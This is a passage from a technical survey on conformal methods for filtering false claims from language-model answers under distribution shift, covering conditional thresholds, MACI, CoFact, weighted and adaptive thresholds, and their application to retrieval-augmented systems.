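where the average is over the calibration distribution. If w belongs to F, the conditional guarantee makes the right-hand side equal to (1−α) × E[w(X)]. A density ratio always averages 1 over the calibration distribution, so factuality in deployment is exactly 1−α.

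In the earlier example, the share of hard questions rose from one third to two thirds. The density ratio is (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2 for easy questions and (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 for hard ones. This ratio is a weighted sum of the indicators for easy and hard, so it belongs to any class that includes both. The same is true of any other mix of easy and hard questions, so the operator doesn't need to know in advance which mix will occur.

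The biography experiment covers a more interesting case. Cherian and colleagues sampled names from Wikipedia, but real users would probably ask about famous people more often. If they asked about each person in proportion to page views v, the density ratio would be v divided by its average. This is a linear function of v, so it belongs to the class of cubic functions, and the guarantee would still hold. (The experimenters capped the views of the most popular 5%, so the guarantee covers this shift only with the same cap.)

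### Shifts outside the class

A group that nobody defined has no such protection. Suppose a fifth of medical questions concern drug interactions, and a filter has 70% factuality on those and 95% on the rest, or 90% overall. If users start asking only about drug interactions, factuality falls to 70%, even if the operator set a separate threshold for medical questions. The density ratio is then 5 for drug interactions and 0 for other medical questions, so a function that gives all medical questions the same value cannot match it.

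An experiment by Noh and colleagues shows how large this loss can be. Their calibration set contained mostly medical answers whose claims recurred when a model answered again, while their test set contained mostly answers whose claims did not. The filter had separate thresholds for low, medium and high values of the risk index, but the index didn't capture this change. With a factuality target of 80%, the low-, medium- and high-risk groups reached 68%, 65% and 77%. Reweighting the calibration answers to resemble the test set raised the low- and medium-risk groups to 76% and 84%, but the high-risk group fell to 75%.

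The guarantee covers only covariate shift, so it excludes concept shift and topics that never occur in the calibration data. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to weights that depend on both inputs and labels, so it can cover some changes in the labels, but the operator still has to specify the class of possible changes in advance.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that the main practical problem with conditional methods is that choosing the class of functions requires knowing precisely which shifts to expect. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* partly addresses this with a very flexible class that can approximate any covariate shift. With such a class, the method no longer guarantees the target exactly, but it estimates how far the result will be from the target.

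New kinds of passage are a particular problem for RAG. If the features describe only the question and the retriever starts returning Northgate's old 60-day policy, the density ratio computed from those features is 1 everywhere, so the threshold function stays the same even though more answers are false.

### Lowering the target to keep more text

On hard questions, a conditional threshold may delete almost everything. Cherian and colleagues give the example of a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. A filter with a 90% target deleted nearly all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer, but a 63% target kept almost all of it. They therefore let the target vary with the question and report it to the user. The procedure has four steps:

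1. Run the conditional filter on held-out answers at many error rates.
2. For each answer, record the lowest error rate at which at least 70% of the claims survive.
3. Fit a function that predicts this error rate from features of the question and answer.
4. Calibrate the filter on fresh data, using the predicted error rate for each answer.

Under the new guarantee, among answers with a stated probability of being factual between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% should be factual. This holds only if F includes functions of the stated probability. In a simulation where F contained only constants, the stated probabilities had no relation to the true ones. Adding the stated error rate as a feature fixed this.

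On MedLFQA, the filter kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers. Its stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the measured ones. However, the measured probabilities depend on labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which wrote the answers and then checked their claims against reference answers, many of which came from language models. Doctors might disagree with those labels.

Noh and colleagues object that high-stakes uses need a fixed, low error rate. A doctor has little use for a paragraph with a 37% chance of containing an error. But a nearly empty answer with a 90% guarantee is no more useful, and readers who see a stated 63% guarantee at least know to check the answer.

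Cherian and colleagues also tuned the scorer to keep as many claims as possible. They combined four existing scores, including the model's own confidence and how often a claim recurred in new answers, and adjusted the weights. Changing the weights also moves the threshold, so the tuning must account for this shift. It can do so because the threshold curve passes through a few calibration answers, whose scores determine how the curve moves. At a 90% target on MedLFQA, tuning raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

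Tuning only for the average guarantee can leave hard cases poorly covered. In a simulation, an earlier method tuned this way produced shorter prediction intervals but had very poor coverage where the data were noisiest. Tuning with the conditional guarantee kept coverage near the target throughout the data. In either case, the final calibration must use answers that weren't used for tuning.

### Multiplying the scores

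The filters described so far judge each claim by its own score, regardless of the answer's length. Noh and colleagues' method, Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference (MACI), instead ranks an answer's claims from highest to lowest score and keeps them in that order as long as the product of the kept claims' scores stays at or above a threshold. If the scores were true probabilities and the claims were independent, this product would be the probability that all the kept claims are true.

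For the Michael Scott biography, with scores of 0.97, 0.93, 0.71 and 0.64, the running products are 0.97, 0.90, 0.64 and 0.41. A threshold of 0.60 keeps the first three claims. To avoid being stricter than necessary, MACI sometimes keeps one more. The probability of this is

(0.64 − 0.60) / (0.64 − 0.41), or about 18%,

so two runs on the same answer can return different text. In this example, the extra claim is the false one about the Michael Scott Paper Company.

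Calibration works as before, with a separate threshold for each group. The scores come from Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, which rate each claim from 0 to 1 without seeing any retrieved passages. MACI takes a weighted average of the three ratings, with weights chosen to let through as few false claims as possible while keeping most true ones.

Noh and colleagues evaluated MACI on their three collections, using 1,500 answers from each for calibration and 500 for testing. The table shows medical answers at a 90% target. Each cell gives factuality, then claim retention.

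| Risk group | Single threshold | Cherian and colleagues | MACI, same scorer | MACI, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 94%, 3% | 91%, 41% | 91%, 49% | 89%, 52% |
| Medium | 89%, 3% | 90%, 39% | 91%, 46% | 91%, 46% |
| High | 88%, 1% | 89%, 22% | 90%, 36% | 89%, 41% |

Most of MACI's advantage remains when it uses the same scorer as the other methods, which counts how often a claim recurs in new answers. The three-model ensemble adds at most five points. On biographies, MACI kept 25% of the claims at the same target, compared with 11% for the method of Cherian and colleagues. MACI kept only 15% on the experts' questions.

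The single-threshold results are probably too pessimistic. Cherian and colleagues used the same kind of score on the same benchmark, and their untuned filter kept 24% of the claims. The baseline's results on the experts' questions are also odd, because factuality was 91% whether the target was 80%, 90% or 95%. A correct conformal filter shouldn't miss a 95% target by four points on average over random splits. One possible reason is that many false claims share the highest possible score, and the baseline never sets its threshold above that score.

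The comparison with Cherian and colleagues isn't entirely fair either. The experiment gave MACI the groups directly, while their conditional method apparently had to approximate them from its original features. But the conditional method accepts group indicators as features, and with them it guarantees the target for each group. This includes groups based on meaning, such as whether a medical question asks for information or advice, which Noh and colleagues argue linear functions can't capture.

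MACI's description also has two inconsistencies. In the main text, MACI multiplies the scores starting with the most confident claim, but an appendix describes code that multiplies one minus each score, starting with the least confident claim. The guarantee holds for either rule, but the argument that MACI keeps as many claims as possible applies only to the first. The published algorithm also uses n, the number of answers in the group, where its proof uses n+1. This hardly matters for a group of 500 answers, but for a group of 60 it lowers expected factuality from 90.2% to 88.5% when the target is 90%.

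### How many labels the groups need

Each group needs enough labelled answers for its own threshold. The table gives the smallest number that allows a finite threshold. With only that many answers, the highest top false score in the group sets the threshold.

| Target factuality | Labelled answers needed per group | For 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 80 |
| 90% | 9 | 180 |
| 95% | 19 | 380 |
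| 99% | 99 | 1,980 |

Setting a reliable threshold for each group takes many labelled answers. With 100 per group, the achieved rate still has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around a 90% target, and 20 groups already require 2,000 labelled answers. If the operator labels random traffic, they must label about 10,000 answers to get 100 on a topic that makes up 1% of questions.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* gives a general bound on the error within a group. The bound is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data and grows with the number of groups. For a group with 10% of 1,000 calibration answers, a 90% target and 95% confidence, one term alone is 84 percentage points. The 3-point variation for separate thresholds is a much better guide to the likely error, but the bound shows that a guarantee for many overlapping groups can quickly become useless.

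When Noh and colleagues divided their answers into 24 groups, average factuality stayed near the target, but results varied widely between runs. Groups of equal size would have had about 60 calibration answers and 20 test answers each, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points. Merging groups with similar scores into 8 clusters made the results more stable. With clusters, however, a group can miss its target by up to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between its top false scores and those of its cluster.

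Stronger guarantees can also require removing a lot of text. Noh and colleagues adapted a method that guarantees the target for each group and across different threshold levels. On biographies at a 90% target, the adapted method kept 1–3% of the claims, while MACI kept 23–28% in the same groups.

Even with plenty of labels, the filter removes a larger share of the answers to hard questions. At an 80% target, MACI kept 51% of the claims about the people with the most page views and 36% of the claims about the people with the fewest. A single threshold would hide this difference by letting through more errors about the obscure people.

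### Grouping answers by what the retriever found

An operator of a RAG system could also group answers by features of the retrieved passages, such as the highest retrieval score or whether the passages disagree. The theory allows this if the system can compute the features without labels and the operator fixes the grouping rule before calibration. No published study appears to have set claim-filter thresholds this way.

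Suppose the retrieved passages conflict for 10% of questions, and a filter with a single threshold leaves a false claim in 55% of those answers and in 5% of the rest. The overall error rate is 10%, but it doubles to 20% if an update to the search index raises the share of conflicts to 30%. If each group had its own threshold, set for a 10% error rate, the overall rate would stay at 10% after the update, provided that the new conflicts resembled the old ones. The filter might have to delete almost every claim from answers with conflicting passages, but it could keep more claims in the other answers.

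Disagreement is probably a better feature for grouping questions than the retrieval score. Helpful pages and highly distracting ones can both have high scores. A new embedding model would also change the scale of the scores, so the old groups would contain different kinds of answers.

A check for disagreement would miss a single outdated page. If the retriever returns only Northgate's old policy, no other page contradicts it, and the answer goes into the group with the looser threshold. The age of the newest retrieved page might identify such cases, but only if the calibration set contains enough answers based on old pages.

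Existing calibration sets are too small for this kind of grouping. If Rehman and Yeh split each of their sets of 30 answers into three equal groups by retrieval score, each group would have 10. At a 90% target, each group's threshold would be the highest of its 10 scores. At 95%, the threshold would be infinite, so the filter would return nothing.

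## Reweighting calibration data and updating the threshold

Separate thresholds protect only the groups that an operator defined before launch. An operator can also monitor incoming traffic and adjust the threshold to match. Mohri and Hashimoto warned that a drastic change in inputs could void their guarantee, but they expected later conformal methods for distribution shift to work within their framework. Most such methods give more weight to calibration answers that resemble current traffic. Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the threshold after each answer, depending on whether the answer contained an error.

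### The weighted threshold

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration score a weight equal to the density ratio of its input. The new answer also has a weight, w, although its top false score is unknown. The threshold is the smallest calibration score r for which

total weight of the calibration scores up to r ≥ (1−α) × (w₁ + … + wₙ + w).

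If no calibration score satisfies this, the threshold is infinite and the filter deletes the whole answer. With equal weights, the rule gives the ordinary threshold.

Suppose nine calibration answers have top false scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the target is 80%. The six lowest scores come from easy questions and the three highest from hard ones. The share of hard questions then doubles from one third to two thirds, so the density ratio is 0.5 for easy questions and 2 for hard ones, as in the earlier example.

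| Weights | Total weight | 80% of total | Weight up to 0.8 | Weight up to 0.9 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Easy 0.5, hard 2, new answer 2 | 11 | 8.8 | 7 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Easy 0.5, hard 2, new answer 4 | 13 | 10.4 | 7 | 9 | Infinite |

The last row describes a new question of a third kind, which is four times as common in deployment as in calibration. The nine calibration answers have too little weight to support a threshold for it, so the user gets an empty answer. Any weight above 2.25 for the new question would have the same effect.

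The proof changes one step of the rank argument. Without a shift, each of the ten answers is equally likely to be the new one, but with a shift, the chance is proportional to the density ratio. If one kind of answer has become twice as common and another is as common as before, an answer of the first kind is twice as likely to be the new one as an answer of the second. A threshold that covers 80% of the total weight therefore covers the new answer's score with a probability of at least 80%. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so this guarantee still holds if the estimated density ratio is wrong by a constant factor.

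In general, the threshold is finite only if the new answer's weight is at most α/(1−α) times the total weight of the calibration answers. With 50 calibration answers, that total is about 50, because density ratios average 1. At a 90% target, the filter therefore returns nothing for questions more than 5.6 times as likely in deployment as in calibration. At a 95% target, the limit is 2.6 times.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aerofoils. They fitted a regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and resampled the rest to create a shift towards certain frequencies and shapes. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary intervals with a 90% target contained the true value 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting the calibration data by the true density ratio, which the researchers knew because they had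 created the shift, raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

Coverage varied more between splits with the weights than it had without the shift, because a few heavily weighted points determined the threshold. A common rule of thumb gives the effective sample size as

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the example with nine answers, the effective sample size is 9²/13.5, or 6. A calibration set of 50 answers with the same mix would have an effective size of about 33, which would raise the standard deviation of long-run factuality at a 90% target from about 4 percentage points to about 5.

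A calibration set can remain useful even if one density ratio is extreme. Pournaderi (2026) shows in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that the reliability of a weighted threshold depends on the variance of the density ratio over the calibration data (the chi-squared divergence) and on the average ratio among the inputs where it is largest. Suppose a topic grows from one question in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Its ratio is 100, but it adds only about 0.1 to the variance and reduces the effective sample size by about 9%. However, questions on that topic would still get empty answers at a 90% target unless the calibration set had at least about 900 answers.

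### Estimating the weights as traffic changes

Tibshirani and colleagues suggest estimating the density ratio from a large set of unlabelled test inputs. A filter in use receives questions one at a time, and the mix of questions may change again before enough have arrived to estimate the ratio. CoFact, Hu and colleagues' method, updates the estimate after every answer and needs labels only for the calibration set.

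The method models the density ratio r as the exponential of a weighted sum of features. If the only feature were the length of the answer, in hundreds of words, a coefficient of 0.7 would double the ratio with every extra hundred words. Fitting the coefficients means making the following quantity small:

average of log(1 + r) over the calibration answers + log(1 + 1/r) for the new answer.

This is the loss of a logistic regression trained to distinguish new answers from calibration answers, where r is the odds that an answer is new. If the regression can't distinguish them, r is 1 for every answer and the threshold doesn't change.

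An estimate based on a long history is slow to react to change, but one based on only the last few answers is noisy. CoFact therefore runs several copies of the model, called experts, with lifetimes of 1, 2, 4, 8 answers and so on. When its lifetime ends, an expert starts again from the current combined estimate. At the 100th answer, for example, the expert with a lifetime of 64 has been learning since the 64th answer, and the one with a lifetime of 8 since the 96th. CoFact needs about a dozen experts to follow 2,000 answers.

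For each new answer, CoFact does the following:

1. It restarts the experts whose lifetimes have ended.
2. It averages the experts' coefficients, giving more influence to those that have performed well.
3. It uses the combined model to estimate the ratio for every calibration answer and for the new one.
4. It computes the weighted threshold and filters the new answer.
5. It updates every expert with the features of the new answer.

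### What the proof promises

Hu and colleagues bound the gap between the average error rate over T answers and the permitted rate α. They assume covariate shift with a bounded density ratio, as defined earlier. The true ratio must also fit the exponential model, and the estimated ratios must not collapse towards zero. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their theorem states that the gap is at most

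max{(V/T)^(2/3), 1/√T} + 1/√n,

where V adds up the changes in the input distribution from each answer to the next. The proof in their appendix supports only a weaker bound, with an exponent of 1/3. For an average change of 0.001 per answer, the first term is 0.01 in the theorem and 0.10 in the proof.

Hu and colleagues write that the gap approaches zero as T and n grow. This holds only if the inputs change more slowly over time, because at a constant rate of change V/T stays the same however long the system runs.

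The proof also has large constants. One step contributes an error of up to 8B × √(log(4T/δ)/n), where B is the largest density ratio and δ is the permitted chance that this step fails. In the medical experiment, n was about 2,400 and T was 2,000. With B = 2 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is 1.13, or 113 percentage points. The true error is probably much smaller, but the proof guarantees no useful level of factuality for an experiment of that size.

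The bound also applies only to the average over the whole period. A filter with 80% factuality in the first half of the year and 100% in the second would meet a 90% target. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold over shorter intervals.

### Tests with simulated shifts

Hu and colleagues tested CoFact with a 90% target on two collections that Cherian and colleagues had used: medical answers from MedLFQA and the Wikipedia biographies, here called WikiData. They split each collection randomly in half for calibration and testing, then drew 2,000 test answers with probabilities that changed over time, so that later draws favoured long answers on MedLFQA and people whose pages have few views on WikiData. The table shows averages over five runs for a gradual, linear shift.

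| Method | MedLFQA: factuality | Claims kept | WikiData: factuality | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard filter | 81.1% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Conditional filter | 94.0% | 38.9% | 72.4% | 91.0% |
| Fixed weights, from the first 500 test inputs | 81.9% | 90.0% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Fixed weights, from all test inputs | 84.9% | 85.6% | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| CoFact | 89.5% | 71.5% | 89.6% | 74.8% |

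CoFact came closest to the target on both collections. It did about as well when the mix followed a wave, alternated between two extremes or switched at random. Under the linear shift, its factuality on MedLFQA had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across runs, so a single deployment could easily end up two or three points below the target.

On WikiData, the standard filter missed the target by only 1.6 points, and fixed weights did almost as well as CoFact while keeping slightly more claims. But an operator could not have used these fixed weights, because they were based on all the test inputs, most of which had not yet arrived.

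The MedLFQA result is more impressive but harder to explain. In another test, the experimenters held the shifted mix constant. A fixed estimate from all the test inputs should then be at least as good as one that starts from nothing, but it reached only 85.9%, while CoFact reached 90.4%. CoFact also kept only 71.3% of the claims, compared with 86.2% for the fixed estimate, so it may have met the target partly by being stricter in general.

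Results with random noise added to the features also raise this possibility. With noise about as large as a typical feature value, factuality on MedLFQA under the linear shift fell only from 89.5% to 88.4%, while the share of claims kept rose to 77.6%. Hu and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness, but a method that relied on tracking the shift accurately should suffer more from that much noise. Noisy ratios can by themselves make a filter stricter, because a new answer that receives too much weight by chance gets a very high or infinite threshold. Assigning the weights at random would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

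The simulation also suited CoFact because it drew test answers with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features, the form CoFact assumes for the density ratio. If CoFact used the same features, its model could fit the shift exactly. Real shifts may take other forms. For example, very short and very long questions about a disease might become more common while those of medium length do not, and a model with a single coefficient for length could not represent that.

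With a smaller calibration set, the filter removed more text, but factuality did not fall. With about 240 labelled answers from MedLFQA, factuality was 92.0% and the filter kept 61.3% of the claims. Even this is far more labelling than in most of the RAG experiments described so far.

### The failure of the conditional filter

The conditional filter's 72.4% on WikiData is surprising, because Cherian and colleagues found its factuality close to the target for both obscure and famous people. Hu and colleagues conclude that guarantees for groups are not enough when the distribution changes. The guarantee did not strictly apply here, because the filter's function class contained cubic functions of page views, while the shift was the exponential of such a function. But a cubic function can often approximate that curve, so this mismatch alone is unlikely to explain a shortfall of almost 18 points.

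A calculation makes it even less likely. Under covariate shift, the new error rate equals the old one multiplied by the average density ratio of the answers that fail. If both filters had an error rate of 10% before the shift, the average ratio was 1.16 (11.6/10) for the standard filter's failures and 2.76 (27.6/10) for the conditional filter's. The conditional filter would therefore have had to make most of its extra errors on obscure people, for whom it is designed to be stricter.

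It seems more likely that the conditional filter missed its target even without a shift. The cause may have been the use of a version of the method that lowers the target to keep more text. Noh and colleagues may mean that version when they write that the method "relaxes guarantees". That version would explain why the filter kept 91.0% of claims on WikiData, but not why it was too strict on MedLFQA.

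The definition of an error may also have differed between calibration and testing. Cherian and colleagues accepted biographies with up to three false claims, while Hu and colleagues count any surviving false claim as an error. If the code calibrated the conditional filter by the first rule and Hu and colleagues tested it by the second, the filter would keep too many claims and miss the target, as it did. Running all the methods on unshifted data would show whether this mismatch occurred, but Hu and colleagues report no such test for the conditional filter.

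The other methods' results on MedLFQA are surprising for a similar reason. The conditional filter kept 38.9% of the claims, close to the 39% that Cherian and colleagues reported for their tuned filter at the same target. But the standard filter kept 91.2%, while the untuned filter of Cherian and colleagues kept only 24%. The shift changes the mix of answers but is unlikely to explain such a large gap. If the methods used different claim scores, comparing them is a poor test of reweighting.

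### Real prompts

Hu and colleagues built WildChat+ to test CoFact on a shift that they had not created. They drew it from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o-mini selected the prompts answerable from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o named the relevant articles. A language model then labelled the claims in ChatGPT's responses by comparing them with passages from those articles. Because labelling was expensive, the researchers used a random sample of 1,450 prompts.

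They sorted the prompts into ten topics and 40 periods, and found that the topics' shares changed over time. If the analysis covered only the 1,450 labelled prompts, each period had about 36. A topic with a constant 10% share would then vary by about 5 percentage points from period to period by chance, so some of the apparent drift may be noise. A permutation test on the dates could check whether the shares changed more than chance would explain.

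Hu and colleagues calibrated on the earlier half of the prompts and tested on the later half. During the first 50 answers, CoFact had too little new traffic to adjust its weights, so it fell short of the 90% target, as did the standard filter. After about 150 answers, CoFact was close to the target, while the standard filter stayed below it. The conditional filter kept more claims but had much lower factuality.

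Each point on the curves behind these results averages an answer with the 50 before it and the 50 after it. With 101 answers, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 3 points around 90%, and repeated runs on the same prompts would not remove it. The improvement over the standard filter is therefore more convincing than the exact level CoFact reached. The early shortfall would matter in practice, because a system whose traffic changes every few weeks might spend much of its time relearning the weights.

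Whether a deletion counts as correct depends on the labels, as one filtered answer from the collection shows. In response to a prompt asking what Visual Studio Code is, CoFact deleted the word "open-source" from the description of Microsoft's code editor. Hu and colleagues count this as successfully removing a hallucination. Microsoft publishes the editor's source code under an open licence but distributes the finished program under a different one, so two careful labellers could disagree about whether "open-source" is accurate.

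### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, needs no density ratio. Instead, it changes the error rate used to choose the threshold. Call this the working error rate. After each answer,

new working rate = old working rate + γ × (α − e),

where e is 1 if a false claim survived and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, an error lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the filter stricter, and a clean answer raises it by 0.0005. The rate therefore stays level when one answer in ten contains an error.

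Adding up the steps gives a guarantee. Once the working rate falls below zero, the filter deletes everything and makes no more errors, so the rate can never fall below −γ. If it starts at α, the average error rate over T answers is at most

α + (α + γ)/(γT).

For 2,000 answers and a step size of 0.005, the bound is 11.05%. It holds for any sequence of answers, including one with a concept shift, but the operator must learn whether each answer contained a false claim before setting the next threshold.

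Hu and colleagues gave this method the true labels and compared it with CoFact under the same linear shift:

| Method and step size | MedLFQA: factuality | Claims kept | WikiData: factuality | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, 0.0005 | 88.2% | 74.7% | 89.4% | 76.6% |
| Adaptive, 0.001 | 90.9% | 63.5% | 90.1% | 75.5% |
| Adaptive, 0.005 | 97.5% | 20.7% | 94.0% | 60.3% |
| Adaptive, 0.01 | 98.6% | 13.1% | 95.2% | 50.4% |
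| CoFact (no labels) | 89.5% | 71.5% | 89.6% | 74.8% |

They conclude that the method is very sensitive to the step size, and that the 0.005 Gibbs and Candès recommend makes the filter too strict. With well-chosen step sizes, the two methods performed about equally well, even though CoFact used no new labels.

The results for the larger steps do not fit the rule, however. If 97.5% of 2,000 MedLFQA answers had no false claims, a step size of 0.005 would have raised the working error rate from 0.10 to

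0.10 + 0.005 × 2,000 × (0.10 − 0.025) = 0.85.

A filter that is allowed errors in 85% of answers deletes almost nothing, yet this one kept only about a fifth of the claims. The code must have differed from the published rule, for example by limiting how far the working rate could rise. These results therefore probably exaggerate the effect of step size, although it does matter, because small steps make the threshold adapt slowly and large ones make it fluctuate.

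Labels from a language model would contain mistakes, so Hu and colleagues also tested a version of the method designed for noisy labels, flipping some of the true labels at random. On MedLFQA, this version reached 89.3% factuality with 5% noise but kept only 34.3% of the claims. With 20% noise, it reached 88.4% factuality and kept 24.9%. On WikiData, it kept over 70% of the claims at both noise levels. This version assumes that the operator knows the labelling error rate and that the rate is the same for every claim, but real labellers probably make more mistakes on difficult claims.

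### Refusing unfamiliar questions

A filter can also refuse questions that look too different from the calibration data. Wang and colleagues' SConU method computes two conformal p-values to test whether a model's uncertainty about a new question is unusual for the calibration set. In the simplest version of such a test, with 50 calibration answers and a significance level of 5%, the filter would refuse any question whose uncertainty is one of the two highest of the 51 values, which would exclude about 4% of ordinary questions.

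This protects against questions that leave the model uncertain, but not against confident mistakes. If a retrieved page states the wrong returns policy for Northgate, the model may repeat it with little uncertainty, and the question would pass. Wang and colleagues also derive the lowest error limit a given calibration set can support, which an operator can use to check whether a target is too strict for the available data.

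*FACTTEST*, a method that tests whether a model's answer is correct, handles covariate shift by rejection sampling. Instead of weighting every calibration example, it keeps each one with a probability equal to its density ratio divided by the largest ratio. In the example with nine answers, it would keep every hard one and a quarter of the easy ones, or 4.5 answers on average. If the largest ratio were 10, only about 5 answers out of 50 would remain, too few for a finite threshold at a 90% target. Weighting usually makes better use of a small calibration set, but rejection sampling allows ordinary conformal methods to be used on the remaining examples.

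*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) also addresses changes of domain. Emmenegger and colleagues use importance weights differently, to evaluate many possible thresholds with one set of sampled answers. Their weights correct for how the threshold affects which answers the system returns, so they do not protect against a change in the questions users ask.

### Reweighting in a RAG system

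None of the CoFact experiments appears to have used retrieval to write the answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the medical answers and the biographies from the prompt alone, and the WildChat+ responses came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A model used Wikipedia passages only later, to label the claims.

CoFact's inputs also leave out the retrieved passages. If the retriever starts returning Northgate's old 60-day policy, the new answers may differ from earlier ones only by a number. Features such as answer length would then hardly change, and the weights would stay near 1.

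An operator could add features of the passages, such as their age or whether they disagree. The calibration set would then need enough answers based on the kinds of passage that become common later. Suppose 2% of the calibration answers relied on outdated pages, but 20% of current answers do. The density ratio is 10 for these answers and about 0.82 for the rest. In a calibration set of 50, only one answer would rely on an outdated page, and the effective sample size would fall to about 19. At a 90% target, a new answer with a weight of 10 needs a calibration set of at least 90, so with only 50 the filter would delete every answer that relied on an outdated page. That would be safe, and perhaps even desirable, but users would get no answer to a fifth of their questions.

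More detailed features, such as a neural embedding of the passages, could capture almost any change in retrieval, but they might also separate old traffic from new almost perfectly. Most calibration answers would then have ratios near zero and new answers would have very large ones, so the calibration answers would carry too little weight to give a finite threshold. The operator has to choose features that relate to factuality and leave out differences that do not affect it, such as a new page layout.

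Reweighting can also fall short when the model is replaced. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 answers to calibrate filters for smaller models. Reweighting those answers could have corrected for differences in length or topic, but not for the different labelling rules. The GPT-4 answers may also have contained few of the kinds of error that the smaller models make.

### Errors that no weights can correct

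The weighted threshold is always either infinite or one of the calibration scores. In the example with nine answers, the highest score is 0.9. If a new kind of false claim scores 0.95, no weights can produce a finite threshold high enough to remove it, so the filter must either let the claim through or delete the whole answer. Planted false claims and convincing errors from misleading passages can both cause this problem when the calibration answers contain nothing similar.

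Under a concept shift, the weights may not change. If Northgate shortens its returns period to 14 days without updating its website, the claim about 30 days becomes false while every density ratio stays at 1. Neither CoFact nor any other method that relies on unlabelled data can detect the change.

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend weighting to label shift, in which the mix of labels changes but the inputs for each label look the same as before. This would help if false claims became more common, provided the new ones resembled the old ones and the operator could find out how much more common they had become. It would not help Northgate, where the label of a single claim has changed.

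New labels can reveal such a change, and adaptive conformal inference could update the threshold using labels for only a random sample of answers, for example one in twenty. With 100 labelled answers out of 2,000 and a step size of 0.05, the average error rate in the sample can exceed a 10% limit by at most 3 percentage points. The larger step makes the filter less stable, because three errors in a row would push the working rate below zero and the filter would delete everything until the rate recovered.

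Even with labels, adaptive conformal inference can only choose among the thresholds that the calibration scores provide. Suppose every answer contains a false claim that scores higher than all of them. Every finite threshold available to the method then lets a false claim through, and only an infinite threshold, which removes every claim, prevents this. Over time, the method would meet a 90% target by returning nothing for 90% of questions and a false claim for the other 10%.
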